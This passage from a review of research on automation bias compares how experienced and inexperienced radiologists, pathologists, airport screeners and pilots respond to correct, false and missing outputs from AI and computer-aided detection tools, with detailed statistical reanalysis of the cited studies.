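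The second mistake was treating the AI's estimates as independent evidence. They are based on the same X-ray the radiologist reads, so the radiologist's own impression already includes part of the AI's evidence. Counting that evidence twice can leave the radiologist with a worse answer than before. The estimates helped when they ruled out a disease with confidence and did harm when they were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out on average.

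*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* analysed 140 participants from this project to see who had gained, measured by the fall in error on a scale from 0 to 100. Individual results ranged from about 1.4 points better with the AI to 1.3 points worse, but years of experience, specialising in chest images and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would gain. When the researchers used all three to divide the radiologists into likely large and small gainers, the predicted large gainers improved by 0.07 points and the predicted small gainers by 0.09.

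Unaided skill did not reliably predict the gain either, and the way the researchers tested this casts doubt on simpler studies. An analyst who has an unlucky run on the images they read without a detector will look unskilled, and will probably do better on the next reading even if the detector's boxes are useless. Because of this regression to the mean, the weakest readers appear to benefit most from any aid.

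To avoid this problem, the researchers measured skill on one set of patients and gain on another. When they used the same patients for both, each extra point of unaided error seemed to produce about 0.36 points of improvement. With separate patients, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Chavaillaz and colleagues avoided the problem by defining their groups by job and comparing aided people with different, unaided people.

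The radiologists' results conflict with the baggage experiment less than they seem to. All the radiologists were qualified, with a median of six years' experience, so the study compared more and less experienced professionals and included no one like the students. The average gain was also close to zero, which would make it hard to find a group that gained more. And with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way for each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

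The type of output may matter as well. The radiologists saw a probability for the whole image, whereas a frame or box also shows where to look. In the baggage experiment, novices' advantage was clearest in locating the weapon. An imagery analyst's detector draws boxes, so the baggage result is the closer match in this respect.

A later analysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), suggests that a link with skill was present among the radiologists but hidden. It used all 227 participants and added a measure of calibration, meaning how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. Among equally calibrated radiologists, those who were less accurate alone gained significantly more from the AI, and among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more. The link with accuracy emerged only after adjusting for calibration, so the less accurate radiologists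 must also have tended to be worse at judging their own accuracy, which reduced their gains. An earlier experiment with online participants who classified images had found both relationships.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) suggests that people with low ability but good calibration may gain the most. Knowing which images they are guessing at could therefore help trainee analysts as much as the detector's accuracy does. The students in the baggage experiment knew they were weaker than the screeners, rating their confidence at 4.4 out of 10 on average compared with the screeners' 7.5, but they still rejected many correct marks.

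No characteristic that is easy to look up predicted which of the 140 radiologists would benefit from AI, so the analysis recommends testing each person with and without it, on cases like those they will meet at work, before deciding who should use it. An agency that assigned detection software by rank or years of service would be relying on a measure that did not predict who would benefit in the largest group of professionals yet studied this way.

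## Are experts misled less by wrong detections?

Experienced readers still lose accuracy when the machine is wrong, but usually less than inexperienced readers do. Most of the evidence concerns wrong outputs that a reader can inspect and reject. Experience seems to protect readers less when the machine draws their attention away from a target or fails to direct them to it, although fewer studies have tested this.

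### Planted errors in mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, it suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings, which guides what doctors do next. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance, making the first ten correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

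| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when suggestion was right (%) | Correct when suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The group sizes come from a 2023 press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The figures for experience come from a trade-press article in Diagnostic Imaging, *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

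The three groups did equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, all three did much worse, but the very experienced radiologists still classified more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones. That gap was 26 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way based on the published spreads, so it is unlikely to be chance even though the very experienced group had only five people. The other two groups performed almost the same, but only eight months of practice separated them.

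More experienced radiologists were clearly less biased by suggested categories that were too high, the closest equivalent to a false mark. Dratsch and colleagues scored this bias for each reader, and it averaged 4.0 for inexperienced, 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

However, the experiment did not test the radiologists without suggestions, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The inexperienced group's gap between 80 and 20 per cent therefore combines what they gained from right suggestions with what they lost from wrong ones. If, for example, the inexperienced radiologists would have classified 40 per cent of the mammograms correctly on their own and the very experienced ones 70 per cent, wrong suggestions would have lowered the inexperienced group's accuracy by 20 points and the very experienced group's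 by 25. Right suggestions would have raised accuracy by 40 and 12 points respectively. The published results would be the same, but the errors would have misled the experts slightly more.

The opening run of ten correct suggestions also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says the run served to establish the system's credibility. If a reader first considered every level of accuracy equally likely and then saw ten correct suggestions in a row, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next one was correct at 11/12, or about 92%. The system was correct on only 28 of the next 40 mammograms, or 70%, so even a rational reader would have started the main test trusting it far too much.

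Radiologists must notice the system's errors to correct that trust, which is easier for experts. Inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore come from discovering sooner that the system was unreliable. Even an ideal novice would follow more false marks than an ideal expert, as the earlier calculations showed, so the gap alone isn't evidence that the inexperienced radiologists used the suggestions badly.

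### The same readers with and without marks

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists search 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial detector and once without. Ten of the scans contained a real error by the detector, a mark on a harmless structure such as a loop in a blood vessel.

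The table shows how the radiologists judged the ten falsely marked places, with three people and therefore 30 judgements in each group.

| Judgements out of 30 | Trainees | Qualified radiologists | Neuroradiology specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly no aneurysm", without marks | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| "Certainly no aneurysm", with marks | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Follow-up MRI recommended, without marks | 9 | 7 | 8 |
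| Follow-up MRI recommended, with marks | 21 | 9 | 6 |

Without marks, the three groups judged these places almost identically. The false marks then changed many of the trainees' answers but had no measurable effect on the specialists'. Different starting points can't explain this difference, although they could explain the mammogram results.

The trainees' unaided answers don't show that they could recognise these structures, though, because a reader who never notices a small loop will also call the artery normal. Once a mark points to the loop, the reader has to decide what it is, and a specialist has seen many more harmless loops. Kim and colleagues found that most of the raised suspicions concerned arteries that the same reader had confidently called normal without the marks.

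With three people per group, one unusual specialist could have changed the result. The researchers also showed everyone five correct marks beforehand to build trust, and asked them to look at the detector's marks before the original scan. Ordering another scan does not always mean a mark changed the reader's mind. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

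The trainees had good reason to value the detector despite its false marks, because it raised the share of aneurysms they found from 69 to 100 per cent. The share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared fell from 81 to 66 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant. The specialists already found 94 per cent of the aneurysms without the detector, so they had little to gain from following its marks.

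Two other experiments also suggest that wrong detections mislead novices more than experts. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the output of an AI that was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students and by 4.8 points across all participants, so the qualified radiographers must have lost much less than the students. Each person read only three examinations, so the study is weak evidence of how people adjust as they see more errors.

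The other experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared radiology residents early in their training with advanced residents who had completed a dedicated period in breast imaging. Misleading AI output nearly halved the early residents' diagnostic accuracy on cancers, while the advanced residents' accuracy held steady. The advanced residents chose the right next step for 88 per cent of cancers when the AI was right and 96 per cent when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Early residents chose the correct BI-RADS category for only 44 per cent of cancers even with correct AI output, so lack of skill explains some of their errors.

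These patients had cancer, so the misleading risk estimates that the advanced residents resisted were presumably too low, which makes them closer to a false all-clear than to a false mark. A few years of relevant training therefore seem to have helped residents resist false reassurance as well as false alarms, at least when they had a particular case to judge.

### Right answers that become wrong

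Medical researchers often count "negative consultations", in which a person first gives the right answer and then abandons it for the machine's wrong one. Goddard and colleagues proposed this measure in a 2012 systematic review of automation bias. *Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) reports that the review found both experts and novices susceptible to automation bias, but novices more strongly affected.

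In the studies that Goddard and colleagues reviewed, people changed a right answer to a wrong one after incorrect advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a similar figure among 28 pathology staff. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with a real AI's estimates. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for a type of DNA test. Of the 560 answers given with the AI, 38 (about 7 per cent) changed from right to wrong in line with an incorrect AI estimate. Another 29 changed from wrong to right in line with a correct one.

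The 7 per cent figure understates the chance that a wrong AI estimate misleads a pathologist, because it is a share of all the answers given with the AI, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong to begin with. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, since someone who estimates 24 per cent in one session could easily say 26 per cent two weeks later.

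Rosbach and colleagues did not split the 38 errors by experience, but they measured how far each person's answer moved towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Holding confidence constant, people with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five, though only two participants had under five years' experience. The score combines responses to correct and incorrect AI estimates, and moving less towards the AI reduces both the harm from its errors and the benefit from its correct estimates. The result shows that experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but not whether they were better at recognising its errors.

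The experiment by de Vries and colleagues is also less informative about experts than its design suggests. Eleven physicians and paediatricians and ten medical students diagnosed broken forearms in children, with deliberately wrong advice in three of the 12 cases. The researchers compared a system that recommended one diagnosis with another that let people test several. When the advice was wrong, the effect of the system on accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .211). The researchers did not report whether the experts resisted wrong advice better than the students overall.

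The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. This is consistent with Goddard and colleagues' review, because the bias can still be weaker in experts. But the 2010 review also covered omission errors, whereas negative consultations are all commission errors, since someone who never notices a problem has no correct answer to abandon. Goddard and colleagues therefore measured the kind of error where a reader's knowledge has the most chance to help.

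### A false frame and a missed knife

Airport screeners can recognise that a detector has marked a harmless item and still miss a weapon because of the mark. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 certified screeners tested with a simulated explosives detector. The screeners had to find bombs, guns and knives in realistic colour X-rays, but the detector was meant to detect only bombs. It put red frames on 48 of the 64 bombs and another 32 on harmless items.

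The researchers varied where those 32 false frames appeared. One group of screeners saw them only in harmless bags. Another saw them only in bags with a gun or a knife outside the frame, an error called a "miscue". A third group saw 16 of each kind. The screeners knew that all these errors could occur, and they had completed 66 practice images with feedback.

The screeners recognised most of the false frames, and agreed with far more of the correct frames than the false ones. But both groups that saw miscues found fewer knives, by about eight percentage points, than the group that saw false frames only in harmless bags. The difference was smaller for guns, which are easier to see. Huegli and colleagues suggest that dealing with the framed item may lead screeners to stop searching the rest of the bag.

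The effect on an affected bag may be larger than eight points. In the group that saw only miscues, half of the 32 bags with a knife had a false frame. If all the extra misses came from those bags, the frames reduced detection there by about 16 points. In the mixed group, only a quarter of the bags with a knife had a false frame, so the same reasoning gives about 32 points. Huegli and colleagues suggest that miscues might do more harm in the mixed group because some false frames there appear in harmless bags, which makes a false frame a much weaker sign of a weapon elsewhere. Screeners who see only miscues can learn to keep looking after they dismiss a frame, since there is always a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Chance differences between the groups could also have contributed, since each condition tested different people.

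The experiment doesn't show whether experience makes this problem better or worse, because it included no novices. Huegli and colleagues call for that comparison. They describe an older experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005), in which students missed most of the knives when a frame marked another spot. That effect was much larger, but the students saw greyscale images, and colour makes weapons easier to find. The 2025 result does show that certification and daily practice don't eliminate the problem.

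Compliance figures would not show when an analyst correctly rejects a false detection but then misses a real target elsewhere in the image. A screener who rejects a false frame and then overlooks a knife would appear to have resisted automation bias. The same could happen with an imagery analyst who correctly dismisses a box around a rock but doesn't notice a launcher at the edge of the picture. To detect this kind of error, researchers have to score every target in the image as well as the response to each mark.

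The screeners' results for bombs are more encouraging. They found 90 to 93 per cent of the bombs, although the detector had framed only 75 per cent. Even if they accepted every correct frame, they must have found at least 60 per cent of the bombs it missed. Screeners train extensively on bombs, and no frame drew their attention elsewhere in those bags. Experts can therefore find many targets that the machine has not marked. But the study had no unaided condition, so we can't tell whether they missed more bombs than usual because there was no frame.

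### Do the results differ by type of error?

The main evidence that experience can make people more vulnerable comes from aviation. Mosier and colleagues reported in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites this result as a reason not to assume that novices are always more susceptible, but doesn't give the size of the difference.

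Pilots with years of flying experience have usually also spent years using automated systems. If the absence of an alert has nearly always meant that nothing was wrong, checking less is natural and may even be reasonable. The extra omission errors could therefore come from long experience with the aid, rather than from skilled people being worse at noticing problems.

Qualified pilots can also follow a wrong instruction that they could have checked. In a simulated engine fire that Mosier and colleagues reported in 1992, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75 per cent did so, even though cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist. Pilots in an emergency have less time to check than people reading mammograms or satellite images, but the result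 shows that experts don't always use the contrary evidence available to them.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence from people who follow it despite knowing that evidence. Experience should help the second group more than the first. A specialist who looks closely at a false mark can recognise a harmless loop, but that knowledge doesn't help with parts of the image the specialist hasn't examined. This would explain why neuroradiologists rejected false marks so well, while screeners who rejected false frames missed knives elsewhere.

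The explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in much more than the type of error. They tested different professions with machines of different reliability, and some had no inexperienced group. Kim and colleagues chose their scans to include correct and false marks, and did not aim to test aneurysms that the detector missed. Many of their readers assumed that commercial software would be tuned to miss very little, and showed little concern about what it might have missed. That attitude could do harm when the software leaves an aneurysm unmarked, though not when it adds a false mark.

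*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison of both types of error in the same readers. Eight pathologists examined 115 throat biopsies with and without AI. The errors were the AI's own. It graded six of the 39 cancers too low, and pathologists using it missed the cancer in 19 of 48 readings of those six slides. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had found the cancer without the AI.

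The AI also labelled three precancerous samples as cancer, and the pathologists corrected all three. (The accuracy figures in the paper imply six such errors.) They accepted about 94 per cent of the AI's correct cancer labels, so a general reluctance to diagnose cancer does not explain this. They seem to have resisted false warnings better than false reassurance, but they made five errors in 48 readings with false reassurance and none in 24 with false warnings, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

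Specialists made less serious errors than their colleagues on the six cancers that the AI graded too low. One specialist rejected the AI's low-grade label and chose a high-grade precancerous one, which was closer to the truth but still wrong. Less experienced pathologists accepted labels as mild as "normal tissue", even though the AI had given all six of its errors low confidence scores. One of the six cancers lay beneath a normal-looking surface, so a pathologist who accepted a mild label would have had little reason to keep looking.

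## Can a detector make the best readers worse on hard cases?

A reanalysis of a British breast-screening trial suggests that a detector can. The software's marks slightly helped most readers with easier cancers, but the six most skilled readers missed more of the hard ones when they had the marks. If the same happens with satellite images, an agency that uses a detector could lose some of the finds that only its best analysts make. However, the result depends on six people, and chance could explain much of it.

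### A trial with no average effect

*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) tested ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) program that marks suspicious regions on mammograms. Fifty readers from the British screening programme (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) judged mammograms from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer. Each reader saw every case twice, once with the marks and once without, and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

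Routine screening had caught 40 of the cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers, which screening had missed although a panel later found signs of them in the same images.

The marks made no significant difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average hit rate ran from 76 to 80 per cent both with and without them, and false alarms hardly changed. In a 2004 report on the trial, the same team found no evidence that the marks affected able and less able readers differently. A second experiment was more likely to show a benefit, because it used 44 cancers that a reader had once missed and favoured those that the program marked. The hit rate rose from 78 to 81 per cent, just short of statistical significance.

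An average effect of zero can mean that readers ignored the marks, or that the marks helped and harmed them about equally. To find out which, a team at City University London obtained the data and compared each reader's two decisions about the same cancer, one with the marks and one without (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005, *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*). When the program had marked the cancer correctly, 147 decisions were right only with the marks and 113 only without them. When it had not, 73 were right only with the marks and 89 only without them. The difference between these two patterns was statistically significant, so the readers had not simply ignored the marks.

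Readers were also inconsistent, reversing themselves in 422 of about 3,000 pairs of decisions. The 220 improvements nearly cancelled out the 202 deteriorations. Many of the reversals probably had nothing to do with the marks, because people often judge the same difficult image differently on different days.

### Sorting the readers and the cancers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, looked for readers and cancers for which the marks helped and others for which they hindered. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the marks, and each reader's skill as their unaided hit rate minus their false-alarm rate. A reader who found 80 per cent of the cancers and recalled 20 per cent of the healthy women would score 0.60. The actual skill scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76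 and averaged 0.57.

Povyakalo and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict the probability that a reader with a given skill score would recall a woman whose cancer had a given difficulty score. They fitted one model to the decisions made without marks and another to those made with them. Each model began with a constant. A stepwise procedure then added terms for skill and difficulty, including their squares, cubes and products, as long as each one improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Both final models included products of skill and difficulty, which matter most because they allow difficulty to affect skilled and unskilled readers differently.

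Povyakalo and colleagues subtracted the unaided prediction from the aided one to estimate the effect of the marks for every combination of skill and difficulty. They plotted these effects as a contour map and looked for the boundary between gains and losses. They divided the readers at a skill score of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, then compared the groups' hit rates using the original decisions.

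| Readers | Cancers | Hit rate without marks | Change with marks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled | 45 easier | 0.898 | +0.016 | +0.003 to +0.028 |
| 44 less skilled | 15 harder | 0.293 | not reported | – |
| 6 most skilled | 45 easier | 0.922 | not reported | – |
| 6 most skilled | 15 harder | 0.404 | −0.145 | −0.257 to −0.034 |

With the detector, the six most skilled readers missed an average of about two more of the 15 hard cancers each, while the other 44 readers found an average of less than one extra cancer each. Across the whole trial, that is about 13 detections lost and 32 gained. The net gain of 19 is close to the net gain of 18 across all the pairs of decisions, so any changes in the two unreported groups must have roughly cancelled out.

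### How much of the fall could be luck?

Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cut-offs after seeing where the map showed gains and losses. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and the confidence intervals do not account for this search. The choice of cut-off also matters a good deal. According to their chart of skill scores, a cut-off of 0.60 would have put 16 readers in the top group instead of six.

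The largest estimates are even less reliable. The greatest predicted loss applies only to the reader with the highest skill score. For moderately hard cancers that the program had marked correctly, this reader's estimated hit rate was 71 per cent without the marks and 28 per cent with them. The estimates for the least skilled reader vary widely. The marks were estimated to raise this reader's hit rate by 29 points on hard cancers that screening had caught, but to lower it by 32 points on hard interval cancers. For easy cancers, both effects were reversed. Flexible curves often behave like this at the edges of the data, where very few observations constrain them.

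A more serious problem is regression to the mean, which can make strong readers appear to do worse with an aid and weak readers appear to do better. Povyakalo and colleagues selected the six readers based on their scores without the marks, and any luck in those scores would not carry over to the session with the marks.

If the six were really no better at finding hard cancers than the other 44, their unaided hit rate of 0.404 would be partly luck, and we would expect them to score about 0.293 in the other session, the same as everyone else. Selection alone would then have produced a fall of 0.111, about three quarters of the fall that Povyakalo and colleagues found.

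That assumption is extreme, because the six probably were somewhat better. But luck could undermine the result even if it explains only part of the fall. The confidence interval for the loss starts at 0.034, so if luck accounts for more than that, the remaining loss could be zero.

A rough estimate of the luck is possible. Hard cancers make up a quarter of all the cancers, so a quarter of any luck on them feeds into a reader's skill score. For a group chosen by that score, the expected luck on hard cancers is:

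¼ × (variance of luck ÷ variance of skill scores) × (group's average score − overall average)

Judging from the chart, the skill scores have a variance of about 0.0055, and the top six readers average about 0.70, which is 0.13 above the overall average. If every decision about a hard cancer were an independent draw with a 31 per cent chance of success, the variance of luck over 15 cancers would be 0.0142, and the top six's expected luck would be about 0.08. Real readers are more consistent, and if they reversed themselves on a quarter of the hard cancers, it would be about 0.05.

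The selection of cancers has the opposite effect. Some cancers counted as hard because several readers happened to miss them in the unaided session, and more readers would find them next time even if the marks were useless. This effect is probably only about 0.01, because each difficulty score averages the decisions of 50 readers.

After both corrections, the estimated loss is between 0.07 and 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. The marks may have harmed the most skilled readers, but the data are also consistent with no effect. This objection is weaker for the small gain of 0.016 among the other 44 readers. Their unaided hit rate on easier cancers was 0.898, compared with 0.901 for all 50 readers, so if all 50 were equally good at these cancers, selection would explain only about 0.003 of the gain.

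Povyakalo and colleagues argued that regression to the mean had little influence because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their unaided hit rates (p = 0.08). This is weak evidence, because the p-value is close to the usual threshold and a reader's overall hit rate depends mostly on easier cancers, which almost everyone found. The relevant comparison is on the hard cancers, where the six had found noticeably more than the others (p of about 0.03 in a standard test on the published counts).

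An earlier paper by the same team, *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), guards better against regression to the mean. Its skill and difficulty scores combined each reader's decisions with and without the marks, so a lucky unaided session counted no more than a lucky aided one. The most skilled 10 to 20 per cent of readers still appeared to miss more cancerous areas of medium difficulty when they had the marks. Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But that group contains only five to ten readers, and they come from the same trial, so the result is not an independent replication.

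### When people and software miss the same targets

The program did worst on the cancers that readers missed most often. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 hard ones. When readers worked without the marks, 70 per cent of their misses were on those 15 cancers. (Another table in the 2013 paper gives the program's total as 45 correctly marked cancers, not 41.)

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, explain why this overlap matters, using methods that engineers developed for backup systems. If a reader looks for suspicious areas alone and then checks the software's marks, a cancer escapes detection only when both miss it. The probability of that is:

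P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two tend to miss the same cancers. It is zero if their errors are unrelated and positive if they tend to err on the same images.

In the British trial, readers without marks missed 24.7 per cent of cancers. The program missed between a quarter and a third, depending on which table is right. If these errors had been unrelated, both would have missed the same 6 to 8 per cent of cancers. Alberdi and colleagues found that the actual figure was 14.3 per cent. Even if readers had acted on every correct mark and lost none of their own detections, their hit rate would have risen by only 10.5 percentage points, compared with 17 to 19 points if the errors had been unrelated.

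A program could therefore be more useful without being more accurate. Suppose it had correctly marked 12 of the hard cancers and 29 of the easier ones, still 41 in total. If the marked cancers were typical of their groups, the possible gain would have been nearly 19 points instead of about 11. Alberdi and colleagues suggest making such software more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss. Developers of detection software for satellite images could do the same by testing analysts without the software and giving extra weight to the vehicles they overlook.

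Overlapping errors explain why the program helped so little with hard cancers, but skilled readers would do worse with it only if it also changed how they judge what they see. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers could judge a suspicious area in exactly the same way whether or not the software had marked it. A reader who notices a faint shadow may dismiss it because the program hasn't marked it. As the earlier calculations showed, even an ideal expert does worse with a detector on the images the detector gets wrong.

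A handbook chapter by the same team, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, overstates the difference between readers when it argues that this harm must fall on the better ones because weaker readers would rarely have found the hard cancers anyway. The 44 less skilled readers made 193 of the 229 unaided detections of hard cancers, so they could also lose many detections.

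If missing marks caused the loss, it should have been clearest on the 15 cancers that the program failed to mark. But when Povyakalo and colleagues analyzed those cancers separately, they found no statistically significant effect on the six most skilled readers. This analysis included about as many decisions as the comparison on hard cancers, so it had a similar chance of detecting a loss of similar size. The six readers did find significantly fewer interval cancers with the marks, by 12 percentage points. Screening records determined which cancers were interval cancers, so this result avoids the problem of selecting hard cancers from the same readings, though not the problem of selecting lucky readers.

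In the 2008 analysis, the skilled readers' losses came on cancerous areas that the program had marked correctly, which makes them even harder to explain. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that marks may distract the best readers. Alternatively, readers may see so many false marks that they learn to be less suspicious of a faint shadow when it is marked. An agency would need a different remedy for each cause. Training analysts to search unmarked areas would not help an expert who dismisses correct marks.

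For readers in general, the evidence that missing marks do harm is stronger. The 2008 analysis examined 82 cancerous areas in the 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had missed. With the marks, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge a correctly marked area suspicious and 3.7 points less likely to judge an unmarked one suspicious. The two effects roughly cancelled out, which helps explain why the original trial found no effect.

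The same analysis showed that counting correct recalls overstates how often readers find the cancer. In about 13.5 per cent of correct recalls of women with cancer, readers had not identified the cancer itself as the suspicious area. The share was the same with and without the marks. Similarly, an analyst might correctly report that a site contains a launcher after mistaking a shed for one.

### A direct test of missing marks

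The original trial included few cancers that the program had missed, so the City University team ran another experiment with more of them. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) selected 60 cases, half of them with cancer. The program had marked ten of the 30 cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places in 11, and placed no marks on the remaining nine.

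Twenty readers from the original trial judged these cases with the marks and found only 52 per cent of the cancers. The researchers had not planned a comparison without marks, but the low score could have meant the cancers were unusually hard, so they gave the same images to 19 other readers without the marks. This group found 68 per cent.

Six experienced readers then reviewed the cancers, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. The table shows the results for the other 24.

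| Cancers | Hit rate with marks (%) | Hit rate without marks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 correctly marked | 81 | 90 |
| 9 marked only in the wrong place | 55 | 67 |
| 5 with no marks at all | 33 | 54 |
| All 24 | 61 | 73 |

The difference was largest when there were no marks at all. The readers had good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring, because roughly one unmarked case in seven had cancer in the original trial. In the new set, one in three did, and nobody had told the readers. Only ten of them returned a questionnaire about the change, and four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Like the radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions at the start of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the readers had learned to trust the software under conditions that no longer applied.

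However, different people read the images with and without marks, and the researchers could not assign them at random. The readers with marks also found fewer of the correctly marked cancers, although that difference was not statistically significant. They raised fewer false alarms too, recalling 10 per cent of the healthy women compared with 14 per cent in the other group. These averages give a d′ of roughly 1.6 with marks and 1.7 without, and a response criterion of about 0.5 with marks and 0.2 without. The two groups were therefore almost equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and the readers with marks had a lower hit rate mostly because they were more cautious.

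This group may have happened to contain more cautious people, or the software itself may have made them cautious. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may be more willing to pass a doubtful image at first glance when they know the software will check it too. The reader would then miss a cancer without ever changing their mind in response to the marks. Observers also saw some readers at work treat a missing mark as evidence that an area was harmless, although the program's instructions warned against this.

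The chapter describes other mammography experiments with similar results. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, the radiologists were less likely to identify visible cancers that the program had not marked. The same people read the images both ways, so a difference between groups cannot explain that result. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, seven radiologists missed more unmarked cancers when the researchers made the software's marks less accurate.

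These experiments support the general claim that missing marks can cause readers to overlook targets. They do not show that the best readers suffer most, because they did not compare more and less skilled readers. The chapter's most relevant evidence on that question comes from spelling and grammar checkers. Galletta and colleagues found that the software's failure to flag an error was more likely to harm people with stronger verbal skills than people with weaker ones.

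## Does knowing about AI protect against over-reliance?

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on military AI that asks states to train personnel in what these systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. The evidence that such knowledge helps is weak. Two surveys in which people identified aircraft seem to show that it does, but the people they compared also differed in other ways. Experiments that teach people about AI and then give them wrong advice have had mixed results.

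### A curve from nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

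In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. Half of the advice was wrong, regardless of who gave it or how well tested the adviser was said to be.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about the right amount. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. To test the idea, they built an "AI background index" from three scores:

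- Knowledge, with a weight of one fifth, came from two quiz questions.
- Familiarity, with a weight of two fifths, reflected how much people had heard or read about AI.
- Experience, also two fifths, covered programming and the use of applications that people recognised as AI.

A statistical model then predicted how often people would switch answers after AI advice.

| Predicted switching (%) | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
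|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19 | 29 | 22 |
| Knowledge | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| Experience | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Combined index | 20 | 25 | 16 |

As the combined index increased, the rate at which participants switched their answers after AI advice rose by five percentage points and then fell by nine. Task skill had an effect of similar size. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

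### What the top of the curve rests on

Only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. Together they would have had about 110 rounds with AI advice, so their switching rate has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points. The predicted fall in switching among the most knowledgeable participants comes mostly from a curve fitted to everyone else's data.

The combined index has a similar problem. Half of the participants scored below 0.20 and three quarters below about 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the published model, a score of x changes the log-odds of switching by:

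1.289x − 1.547x²

This expression peaks at x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or 0.42. For more than three quarters of participants, then, the model predicts that a little more AI background would mean more switching. (The raw averages, without controls for age, education and other factors, peak much earlier, near the middle of the sample.)

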